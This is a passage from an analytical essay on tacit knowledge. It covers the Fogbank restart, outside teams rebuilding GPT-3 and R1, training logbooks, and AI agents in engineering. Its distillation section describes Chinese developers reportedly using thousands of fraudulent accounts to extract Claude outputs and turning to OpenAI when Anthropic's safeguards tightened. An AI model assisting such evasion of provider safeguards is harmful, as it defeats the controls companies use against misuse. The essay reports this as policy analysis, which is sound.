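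The laboratories also taught people directly. Los Alamos set up a two-year course for new designers, with a thesis that senior designers examined, and Sandia gave about a dozen junior engineers a year of training. The senior designers mixed technical lessons with stories of old successes and failures. One young physicist told McNamara that he was "learning the lore". McNamara found the weapons programmes healthy nearly fifteen years after the last test, and argued that the laboratories' continuing mission did more than the archives to preserve the expertise. This counts against the idea that a test ban would lead to "uninvention", though without tests nobody can fully check how good the new designers are.

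Buffett (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons*, is less optimistic. She found that neither the working environment nor the data system at Livermore helped staff to pass on tacit knowledge. She wrote the paper as an Air Force nurse studying at the Air War College, so it has less weight than research based on years of fieldwork. She also wrongly claims that the Department of Energy had not recognised the problem; the department warned in 1995 that the skills would "atrophy".

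Her comparison with civilian nuclear power is more useful. Power companies were also losing experienced staff, but they could discuss the problem openly, and a 2007 conference drew more than 100 papers from 40 nations. The rule suggests that they had a stronger incentive to write because they had more potential readers and fewer secrets to protect.

### Fogbank

The United States took ten years to resume making Fogbank, a material it needed to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. In March 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the government had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew the process had since retired or left.

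While the original plant was running, a new worker could ask an experienced one instead of relying on written records. After it closed, there were no new workers to teach, and the people in charge may not have expected to need the material again. The consequences of the poor records became clear only when someone tried to restart production.

Los Alamos published its own account in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. Engineers had tried to make the new plant equivalent to the old one, but some design records were vague and some new equipment was not identical. The plant's first material did not meet the quality requirements. Under deadline pressure, staff changed several parts of the process at once and made acceptable material in 2008, without knowing which change had solved the problem.

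They found the cause by studying the process after production had resumed. Modern cleaning of one ingredient was removing an impurity that the finished material needed and that the old process had left in. The original makers had not known this, so they could not have written it down or passed it on to an apprentice, even one who worked beside them for years.

Fogbank is therefore only partly a case of lost tacit knowledge. Experienced staff and better records of the equipment would have helped, but the cause of the failure was a fact that nobody had ever known, like the difference in local materials that may explain the Belgian poliovirus researcher's failure. To guard against such gaps, the original makers would have had to record things that seemed irrelevant, such as the full composition of every ingredient, or keep samples for later analysis. Either would have taken more effort than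 writing down what they thought important.

Missing knowledge also accounts for only part of the ten years. The government had to build a new plant that met modern safety rules, and construction ran late.

### Language models that infer experts' rules

Having experts write down their know-how is expensive, partly because they have to work out what they know before they can explain it. *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge* (Cowan and Foray, 1997) divides codification into building a model of the knowledge, creating a language for it and writing the messages. It argues that new technology generally makes this work cheaper. Large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text, might now do part of all three tasks by learning from what experts do.

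*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mathematics tutoring. The researchers used 700 real conversations in which a pupil aged roughly 6 to 11 made a mistake. Each came with a novice tutor's reply and a better one from an expert. They gave examples to the language model GPT-4o and asked it to write down the steps the experts seemed to follow. They then compared its guidance with a three-step method that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors.

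In one study, GPT-4o used the guidance to respond to pupils' mistakes. In another, people with no experience of tutoring mathematics read it before writing their own replies. The second study had five groups of 85 to 99 people, one of which received no guidance. In both studies, guidance inferred from the conversations led to better replies than the experts' own method did. It also narrowed the gap between the novices' scores and the experts'.

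The model seems to have learned mostly how the experts communicated with pupils. This fits Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell, since the experts had not fully described what they did. However, GPT-4o also rated the replies for usefulness, care and how human they sounded, so it may have favoured advice like its own. Cho and colleagues had eight experienced tutors rate 40 conversations to check the criteria. Neither set of ratings measured whether pupils learned more mathematics.

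If such methods work more widely, the rule would justify writing documents for smaller groups of learners. Suppose a model cuts the time needed to write the document from 400 hours to 100, including the time people spend recording the experts and checking the result. Five learners still save 300 hours, which is now more than the writing takes. The time saved exceeds the time spent with the second learner instead of the seventh. Writing a new version every year for four learners also becomes worthwhile, since they save 240 hours between them.

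If writing took less time, small groups and fast-moving fields would change the most. Knowledge that thousands of people want is often worth writing down already, as with the published guides to training AI models. Secret work would change less. If the expected loss from a leak is still 1,000 hours, a document for five learners is still not worth writing. Recordings of experts at work would also become more sensitive, because a thief with a language model might be able to extract rules that the experts had never stated.

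Tutoring by text is unusually easy to capture because the conversation contains nearly everything the expert did. A scientist's work at the bench also involves touch, timing and small corrections that a written log leaves out. Video and sensors could capture some of this, at a cost that belongs in F, but readers would still have to practise the movements. A model trained on the behaviour of the original Fogbank workers could not have shown that the impurity mattered, because the workers did not know it was there to control.

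## Outside teams that rebuilt frontier language models

When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, it published a long paper on the model's design and training. It did not release the training software or the model's 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who wanted an equivalent had to build one from a description, much as Khariton's team built a bomb from Fuchs's papers. Several teams tried, and some kept unusually good records.

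### Rebuilding GPT-3

In 2022 Ben Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Cottier estimates that the AI company DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's announcement. A team at Meta was the first to set out to reproduce GPT-3 and succeed, publishing OPT-175B after 23 months. The table gives Cottier's estimates for the two projects.

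| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Total computing cost, with experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |

The cost totals are rough. Cottier's 90 per cent range for GPT-3 runs from $15 million to $130 million, and he had to guess how much each team spent on trial runs. Newer chips account for much of the saving, since Meta's were up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. The short timetable also leaves out the experience Meta's researchers had already gained from training similar models with up to 13 billion parameters.

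In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) explain that they took most of their settings from the GPT-3 paper to reduce the risk of unstable training. Training still went wrong repeatedly. The loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, sometimes shot up when it should have been falling. The team could usually recover by going back to an earlier saved copy of the model and adjusting its parameters by smaller amounts at each step. It also tried another method of adjusting the parameters, but switched back when that soon stopped helping. Hardware faults caused at least 35 manual restarts in two months.

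The GPT-3 paper gave Meta the settings but not the judgement about what to do when those settings failed. Meta's engineers could develop that judgement by trial and error because they saw failures quickly and could restart from a saved copy instead of losing the whole run.

OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of the standard language tasks the team used and did worse on a few others. On one test, the team could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even when it ran GPT-3 itself through OpenAI's paid service. The team suspected that OpenAI had set up the test differently, which would be a small case of relational tacit knowledge.

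### Computing power and skilled people

Cottier ranks computing power as the biggest obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering. He thinks training data and new ideas mattered much less, because data was cheap by comparison and most of the ideas were public. In his model of an average project, computing costs 16 times as much as salaries, with a range of 3 to 81.

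He warns that the need for skilled people may have been a large constraint even though the salary bill was small, because salaries do not include the time and money needed to produce enough people with the right experience. A researcher who trained large models told him that universities struggled to hire engineers who could spread one training run across many machines, a skill doctoral students do not usually learn.

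Money can partly make up for missing skill. Cottier estimates that with about $2 million for computing, only the three to seven leading laboratories had the people and hardware to reproduce GPT-3. With about $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could do it, because the money would cover failed runs and inefficient use of rented chips. He thinks these figures are 70 per cent likely to be broadly right. If they are, weaker skills and hardware made the project about five times as expensive but did not prevent it.

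DeepMind and Google already had the engineers and the chips. Cottier thinks they mainly lacked the insight that much larger models would be so useful, and he guesses that GPT-3 brought their work forward by about six months. The announcement of GPT-3 had some of the same effect as the first atomic tests, which showed later programmes that a bomb was possible.

### EleutherAI and BLOOM

EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met on the chat service Discord, set out to reproduce GPT-3 in July 2020. Most of its early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group first built models with 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters. In early 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters and was the largest English language model that anyone could download at the time, but was weaker than GPT-3.

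In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) describe training a model with 96 chips, about a tenth of the number Meta used for OPT-175B. They lacked the resources to test different settings at full size, so they chose a learning rate between those OpenAI had published for a smaller and a larger model. They also discovered a mistake in their code when training was too far along to restart. Later experiments on small models suggested that the mistake had done no harm.

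The attempt to reproduce GPT-3 stopped for lack of computing power, but whether more chips would have been enough is disputed. Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that the group probably could have reproduced GPT-3 if CoreWeave, which lent the chips, had offered more. He later put the chance that the group had the necessary talent at 40 to 50 per cent. Cottier thought this was probably too high, because the group had never faced the problems that appear at GPT-3's size, but he still put its chance of success above 20 per cent.

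The group's size and membership also limited what it could do. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) report in *EleutherAI* that volunteers often lost interest, delivered work late or never delivered it. But they also recall people with little background in computer science becoming core contributors within weeks. Nearly all the group's discussion was in writing, which newcomers could search. If these anecdotes are typical, people could learn much of the know-how from text as long as someone was there to answer questions.

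Having a finished model did not always mean a team could use it. Black and colleagues could not get Megatron-11B, a publicly released model, to work at all with the code that came with it.

BLOOM, completed in 2022, relied on a larger collaboration. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Hugging Face and French researchers obtained a public grant of about €3 million worth of time on a French supercomputer. More than 1,200 people registered to take part, and hundreds contributed. The model had 176 billion parameters, and anyone could download it. Cottier attributes its success partly to its openness, which let the most capable contributors come forward, but a covert programme could not recruit this way.

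### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever led to good answers. It did not publish the details of its method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. A little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model that anyone could download.

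DeepSeek therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what it involved, but it had to find its own procedure. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, explains that DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to its existing model, V3. Simple rules rewarded the model for correct answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and for using the right format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well. But DeepSeek's researchers report in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese.

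The researchers fixed these faults in four stages:

1. They trained V3 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. They applied reinforcement learning to reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. They had the model produce many answers, kept the best, and trained it on these and other material, about 800,000 examples in all.
4. They applied reinforcement learning again, this time to a wide range of tasks, with rewards for helpful and harmless answers.

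According to the survey, the less exact rewards in the fourth stage work only after the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid. Developers might otherwise learn this only from failed runs. DeepSeek's paper also described two approaches that its researchers tried without success, which can save other teams as much time as a description of what worked. DeepSeek also published the model's parameters, but not its training data or full training code.

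DeepSeek needed more than the four months between OpenAI's announcement of o1 and the release of R1. It had published the learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before the o1 announcement, so its researchers were already working on related problems.

### The gap between open-weight and closed models

R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters and run it. Researchers often estimate how far followers are behind by comparing the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many tests. A year earlier, it had used other methods and estimated a lag of about a year.

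The three-month figure predates the 2026 models and may no longer hold. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as not quite as capable as the leading American models but far cheaper.

Even an accurate figure for the gap would not show how much tacit knowledge the followers lack. A large gap may be due to a shortage of chips, which Cottier found to be the main obstacle for models like GPT-3. If the gap is small, that may mean only that the leaders have shown what is possible, so followers do not waste money on approaches that fail. Open-weight developers are also not always outsiders, since OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025.

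The dates are a further problem, because companies often finish a model months before announcing it. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before announcing it. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020 and published it a year later. DeepMind's lag was therefore 19 months between publications, but about 14 months between the ends of training. Cottier's figure of seven months runs from OpenAI's announcement to the end of Gopher's training. A developer that matches the newest public model may still be well behind the leader's internal models.

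### What distillation may have supplied

Followers may also have narrowed the gap by distillation, training their own models on the leaders' outputs. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies object when competitors distill their models in breach of their terms of service.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Anthropic later counted more than 23 million exchanges by Moonshot alone between May and July 2026. It also alleged that Moonshot had secretly forwarded its customers' questions to Claude, passed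 off the answers as its own model's work and kept the exchanges as training data.

The American government made a stronger claim in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six companies of such campaigns and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. According to the agencies, DeepSeek used distillation to train both V3 and R1. If so, R1 is weaker evidence that an outside team can work out a frontier method on its own.

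Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said they had not deliberately trained the underlying model on text generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that some web pages they had collected contained such text. The Chinese government has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese developers.

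Outsiders cannot easily check either side's account. OpenAI said on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. In October, anonymous sources claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has published server logs or training data to support this. The accusers also have a commercial interest in presenting their rivals' success as copying. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

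Judging by the published numbers, distillation could replace some of the work in later training stages, but probably not much of the basic training. The agencies estimate that the six companies extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words). DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for V3's basic training, so copied answers are unlikely to have made up much of it. But R1's third stage used only about 800,000 examples. Sixteen million exchanges, even divided among three companies, could supply plenty of material for a stage of that size.

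A company that distils can therefore obtain examples of good reasoning without knowing how the leader taught its model to produce them. It still has to keep a large training run stable, which Meta's engineers struggled to do with OPT-175B. It also continues to depend on the leader for new examples, as PCR users depend on their suppliers.

If this dependence is strong, cutting off access should make the followers fall further behind. Anthropic says early evidence shows that its new safeguards reduce the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. This could have tested the prediction, but sources told reporters that the Chinese companies turned instead to OpenAI, whose defences they considered weaker.

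Companies outside China also use other developers' models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, generated some of its early training data with models that included Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

### Well-funded teams that fell short

Teams usually publish their successes but often say nothing about their failures, so the record makes reproduction look easier than it is. One early disappointment was PanGu-alpha, a 2021 model from the Chinese company Huawei and several partners. It had more parameters than GPT-3, but Cottier estimates that it was trained with only about a sixth of the computing power, and he is confident that it was less capable. He could not tell whether its makers ran out of time or money, or met a technical problem they did not know how to fix, and only the technical problem would count as missing skill.

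Meta's difficulties with Llama 4 are more striking because the company had reproduced GPT-3 three years earlier and had far more computing power by 2025. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models. An experimental version of one had ranked second on LMArena, where users choose between two anonymous answers, but the downloadable version ranked much lower. Meta also announced a far larger model, Behemoth, and then postponed it. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth enough to justify a release.

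Most explanations of Meta's difficulties come from journalists and outside analysts. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, blamed several technical decisions, including a way of processing long texts in separate blocks and changes to the model's design and data partway through training. It also thought Meta had struggled to apply the results of small experiments to one large training run. If this is right, Meta had the money, the chips and DeepSeek's published methods but lacked some of the judgement needed to combine them.

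Management is another possible explanation, as it was for the Soviet biological programme. Meta was in a hurry to respond to its competitors, and most of the researchers credited on the first Llama paper had left by then. The company may have lost collective skill when they left, or the problems that drove them away may have harmed the project directly. A published record of Behemoth's training, like the one Meta released for OPT-175B, could show which decisions were mistakes and whether anyone objected to them at the time.

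## How AI training know-how spreads and how long it stays scarce

A few teams have left detailed records of what training a large model takes besides money, chips and published methods. Meta's engineers kept a 114-page logbook while they trained OPT-175B in late 2021. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is a newer account from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The team trained a 375-billion-parameter model, first on 15.1 trillion tokens of general text and then on more specialised material, and released its logs, data and code.

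### What the know-how consists of

Engineers have to recognise when a run is going wrong and work out why. During the main stage of training, the Abu Dhabi team's model had 376 episodes in which the loss, or prediction error, jumped well above its recent level. Most were brief, but the team had to rewind the run by more than 250 steps 40 times. At Meta, Zhang and colleagues noticed that trouble tended to coincide with a scaling factor in the software falling to zero and with unusually large values in the model's last layer, so they chose restart points where both still looked normal, rather than going by the loss alone.

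The cause of a training problem can be far from where the symptom appears. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces 16 small dips in the loss in each phase of training to duplicate texts, which the team's sorting method had placed at about the same position in each of 16 data files. The team left the duplicates in because removing them would have been difficult. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a fault in which parts of the model stop working although the usual statistics look normal. Its team built monitoring around three recurring faults and saw only one loss spike in the whole run.

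Hardware failures are a constant problem because the chips work in step and one failure stops the whole job. *LLM360 K2* (2025), on an earlier model in the Abu Dhabi family, reports trouble almost every week with 480 chips. Meta used about twice as many for OPT-175B and had to replace more than 100 machines in two months. An online note, *OPT-175B*, estimates that the run made progress only 52 to 59 per cent of the time. According to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, idle machines cost $2,500 an hour by the logbook's figure, so engineers had to decide quickly whether to repair, replace or restart.

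Choosing the training text also takes experience. Zhang and colleagues dropped parts of a public collection partly because those parts seemed to make a smaller model unstable. The Abu Dhabi team chose its mixture by predicting how a full-size model would score on standard tests, because the mixture that scores best in small models can be the wrong one for a large model. The predicted scores were better with more web text.

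The hardest judgement may be which results from small experiments will hold at full size. The Abu Dhabi team had to choose a batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. It planned on 67 million tokens, close to what DeepSeek had used for V3, and tested this choice on three small models. Halving the batch lowered the loss on the training text by 2.7 to 5.1 per cent. On text the models had not seen, the improvement was only 1.1 per cent for one model and 0.4 per cent for another, and the third did slightly worse. The team halved the batch for the large model anyway, though only a second full-size run could show whether that was right.

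Experience from one run can also mislead engineers in the next. When the Abu Dhabi group trained its previous model, the vast majority of loss spikes came early. In most of the new runs, many came later, probably because the team kept adjusting the parameters by large amounts until the end.

| Know-how | Closest of Collins's kinds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing unstable runs | Relational | Once someone has found a cause, a sentence can pass it on |
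| Handling hardware failures | Collective | Engineers, data-centre staff and suppliers each know a part |
| Choosing data | Relational | Companies could publish their recipes but mostly keep them secret |
| Judging small experiments | Partly collective, partly personal judgement | People learn it by comparing forecasts with full-size runs, and few teams have many |

Almost none of this knowledge is somatic. An experienced engineer may be better at spotting a worrying curve, but the work needs no manual skill. Most of it also leaves a record on a computer. Both facts should make training know-how easier to write down than laboratory skill. Some of the gaps are missing knowledge rather than tacit knowledge. For example, nobody knew what caused the dips in Mellum2's loss until someone investigated them.

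### Why a valuable insight can be small

RAND, an American research organisation, studied how such knowledge leaks in a report of July 2026. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, define an algorithmic insight as a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. They name four properties that affect how easily one leaks:

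- **Complexity:** a trick that takes three sentences to explain is easier to pass on than tens of thousands of lines of code.
- **Access:** the more staff who need an insight for their work, the more people can reveal it.
- **Medium:** an insight may be in code, in documents or only in someone's memory.
- **Observability:** outsiders can infer some insights from a product, as they could with the idea of a reasoning model, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

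An insight's value to someone else also depends on its transferability, which is how well it works on other models and hardware, and its shelf life, which is how long it stays useful before others discover it or something better replaces it. The Abu Dhabi team's batch size is a single number that anyone could repeat, but it suits only models and training plans similar to the team's own. The method of testing batch sizes transfers better but takes longer to explain.

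Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Their main example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The mechanism is very important, but participants in their workshop said it was compact enough to leak in a casual conversation at a party. This is the judgement of 20 experts consulted from May 2025, not a count of leaks, and Google's researchers published the transformer openly.

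An idea short enough to pass on at a party helps only a listener who can use it, so it need not contradict Collins's finding that builders of the TEA laser learned little from people who had never made one work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a stolen training recipe helps only those with enough computing power, data and engineering talent. Others could sell it or use it to fill one particular gap. The people who gain most from a leak are therefore likely to be close competitors, who already have most of the tacit knowledge. These requirements matter less for techniques that developers apply after basic training, because a small team can try those cheaply on an open-weight model.

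### Researchers who change employers

Hiring an experienced researcher brings in the idea and some of the judgement needed to use it. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes leading companies recruiting from the same small pool. In 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, and was reportedly returning to OpenAI. Meta spent heavily on recruits, several of whom soon left.

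Companies would probably not pay so much if they could get the same help from published papers. But pay is a poor measure of what existing know-how is worth, because an employer is also paying for a researcher's future ideas and reputation, and to keep both from its rivals. Some researchers also change jobs to get shares before a company goes public. Others think their expertise will command high pay only briefly, because AI may take over much of the work.

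A researcher who changes employers takes their own judgement and any secrets that the law and their contract do not protect, but cannot take the rest of the team. Axios notes that departures interrupt projects that depend on institutional knowledge and people who have worked together for a long time. The old employer may therefore lose collective knowledge that the new one does not gain.

Most of the moves Axios describes are between well-funded American companies. They help explain why those companies stay close to one another, but they are little evidence of whether the know-how reaches outsiders. Hiring can also lead to legal disputes. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing the company, alleging that it used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates.

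### Logbooks, guides and shared software

Publication reaches many more people than hiring does. According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta released its logbook so that others could "more easily build on our work". *Resources* (2024) recommends several such logbooks for learning how to deal with unstable training. In August 2026, Argonne National Laboratory's course *Pretraining LLMs* taught people already familiar with supercomputers how to train language models on them. Argonne described the course as "lessons-learned, not a survey".

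A logbook adds the reasons behind decisions to the numbers a computer records automatically. *Infrastructure and platforms for training* points out that training curves do not explain why an engineer changed a setting or stopped a run. McNamara found that old memos about nuclear tests also left out such reasons. The training notes also describe a bug that Meta recorded in the code that split its model across chips. The bug had wasted some of Meta's early runs, so later teams know to test that code first.

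Technical reports let teams start from choices other developers have made. For three of its smaller models, the Abu Dhabi team copied the basic dimensions of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team still had to adjust the training to its own data and machines.

Shared software removes the need for some know-how. In September 2019 the chip company NVIDIA published Megatron-LM, which splits a model across many chips. Microsoft's DeepSpeed serves a similar purpose and reduces memory use. Megatron-LM became part of the code for OPT-175B, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM. A graduate student who had reproduced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, said that a high school student could do the same with Megatron-LM and enough money. Sid Black of EleutherAI was glad to have both tools but found them frustrating and slow to extend.

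Software has also taken over much of the work of handling failures. Meta's engineers had often restarted OPT-175B's training run by hand. When the company trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it had 419 failures in 54 days, roughly one every three hours, and software handled about 99 per cent of them. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) describes a program that replaces a failed machine with a spare and restarts the run. The program also catches machines that keep running but produce meaningless numbers, which could otherwise ruin the saved copies of the model.

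The Abu Dhabi team's monitor checked the loss every 30 minutes and rewound the run if the loss stayed too high. This is de-skilling of the kind that made PCR routine, and it has similar limits. The monitor's thresholds suited only that run, and it could restart the run repeatedly from the same bad point. An engineer still had to set the thresholds and notice when the monitor was making things worse.

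New hardware also brings new problems. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the first large training runs on NVIDIA's B300 chips, which had recurring faults that updates later reduced. Some early versions of the main software library did not fully support the chips, and some later ones ran slowly, so the team tried successive versions to find one that worked. For other parts of the job, Arcee hired specialists, with DatologyAI preparing its training data and Prime Intellect managing its chips. A company with money can therefore avoid learning some of the necessary skills if someone will sell it the service.

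### AI agents that do the engineering

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks such as writing and testing code, now do a large share of the engineering at the companies that build them. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May. In September, the company said Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had a system able to do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days.

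The companies made these measurements themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind its 26 per cent figure. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. The share of code an agent writes is also weak evidence of who chose the data or decided to stop a failing run.

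*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) independently tested agents on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This is limited evidence that agents are better at engineering than at research judgement, because the test covered only two cases and newer models have since been released.

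Agents can also lack a team's unwritten rules. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a coding agent that confidently submitted a well-formed program that failed every test because the agent did not know the project's undocumented conventions. To fix this, the researchers had the system discover such rules by working on the code, then attach them to the parts of the program where they applied. A company that does this gets better agents, but it also writes its tacit knowledge into a file that someone could copy.

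Agents may spread some kinds of training know-how and concentrate others. Anyone who can pay for a good public agent can get help with Megatron-LM or a failing machine, which should spread routine engineering skills. The skill of judging full-size experiments is more likely to stay concentrated in the leading companies, which can use their best agents before customers can and have private records of many large runs. If the method Cho and colleagues used on tutoring conversations also works on those records, the companies could extract rules their engineers never stated. A useful test would be to give the same training run, with hidden faults, to a small team with a public agent and to engineers from a leading company, then compare their decisions.

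### How long inside knowledge lasts

The best-known estimate of what insiders know comes from Buck Shlegeris, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. His median guess is that an outsider would have to see 2.5 months into the future to learn as much as an employee of a leading company knows today.

The figure measures information that would help Shlegeris make AI safer, not information that would help a competitor train a model. He thinks the most important inside information is how companies train and control their models, and the least important is advances in algorithms. A competitor might rank them the other way round. Shlegeris is also unusually well informed for an outsider, because he talks to company researchers and hears rumours, so someone without his contacts would be further behind.

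The evidence for Shlegeris's number is weak. He says he is not very sure of it and would like someone to run a proper survey. The number is close to the median estimate of the company staff he asked, but he does not say how many he asked, and they probably belong to his own social circles.

The individual secrets he mentions lasted longer. OpenAI finished the basic training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. It kept the work behind o1 secret for about ten months, from November 2023 at the latest until September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, so about 14 months passed before anyone could download a comparable model. For most of that time, OpenAI had not yet shown that the approach worked. But these are memorable cases, and lesser secrets may have lasted only weeks.

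RAND's report allows a rough estimate of what an efficiency secret is worth in time. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, an insight that cuts the computing power needed by a factor of k would be worth

8 × log₂ k months

of the field's average progress. A secret that halves the computing power would be worth eight months, and one that saves a fifth about two and a half. This does not predict when a rival will discover the same trick, and a rich rival could simply buy more chips. It also leaves out insights that make new abilities possible, which may be worth more.

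### Is the know-how becoming scarcer?

Secrecy and scale could both make training know-how scarcer. OpenAI published GPT-3's main settings in 2020 but did not publish the method behind o1 in 2024. The Abu Dhabi team says that open releases most rarely disclose how developers build their training data. Shlegeris expects the leading company to become more secretive if its own AI systems speed up its research, because it would be under less pressure to release each model. He also expects companies to sell more finished products, which reveal less about the models inside them.

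Better security would have a similar effect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing insights among separate teams, so that few people know everything. At the strictest level they describe, a researcher would not know who works on the other teams. Someone who left such a company could take only a small part of its know-how. But similar divisions held back the Soviet biological programme, and the RAND team accepts that strict secrecy would slow research.

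The scale of large training runs limits who can practise them. Meta found that settings from smaller models did not always suit OPT-175B, so a team that has trained only small models has not met some of the problems of large ones. As runs become more expensive, fewer organisations can afford to learn from a failed one. Better ways to predict large runs from small experiments would help teams without this experience, but the best evidence for such predictions comes from full-size runs.

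The strongest counterevidence is that Arcee and a university team in Abu Dhabi could both train large models by 2026, using public methods, shared software and some bought services. The university team's model scored well against other open models on many coding and agent tests, though it was weaker on expert-level science. Many more teams can now do what only a few companies could do in 2020, as long as they can pay for the chips. The newest know-how can still become scarcer. The short lag of open-weight models does not rule this out because, as Shlegeris notes, distillation can make their developers' methods look more advanced than they are.

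## Whether AI assistants pass on hands-on laboratory skill

Engineers can pass on most of what they know about training AI models through a screen. Biologists also rely on manual skill and a feel for living material, so laboratory work is a harder test of whether an AI assistant can replace a teacher. Researchers have tested whether a model can answer questions about laboratory problems, whether novices answer them better with a model, and whether novices with a model can do the laboratory work itself. The studies of novices measure uplift, which is how much better people perform with an AI model than people who have only other resources, such as the internet.

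In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that public models did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack beyond what internet access already allowed. Within months, models were outscoring experts on written biology tests, which made it more urgent to find out what those scores meant for hands-on laboratory work.

### What a model can answer

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, 172 of which need images. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

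The experts' average score was only about 22 per cent, partly because the marking is strict, so they knew much more than their scores suggest. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. A virologist who judges each of six statements correctly 78 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole question right only about 22 per cent of the time.

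*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), an earlier set of questions about dangerous knowledge, counts the ability to troubleshoot experiments as a type of tacit knowledge. That is reasonable for relational tacit knowledge. But written tests can only test know-how that somebody has put into words, so they can't measure whether a person can handle a sample without contaminating it.

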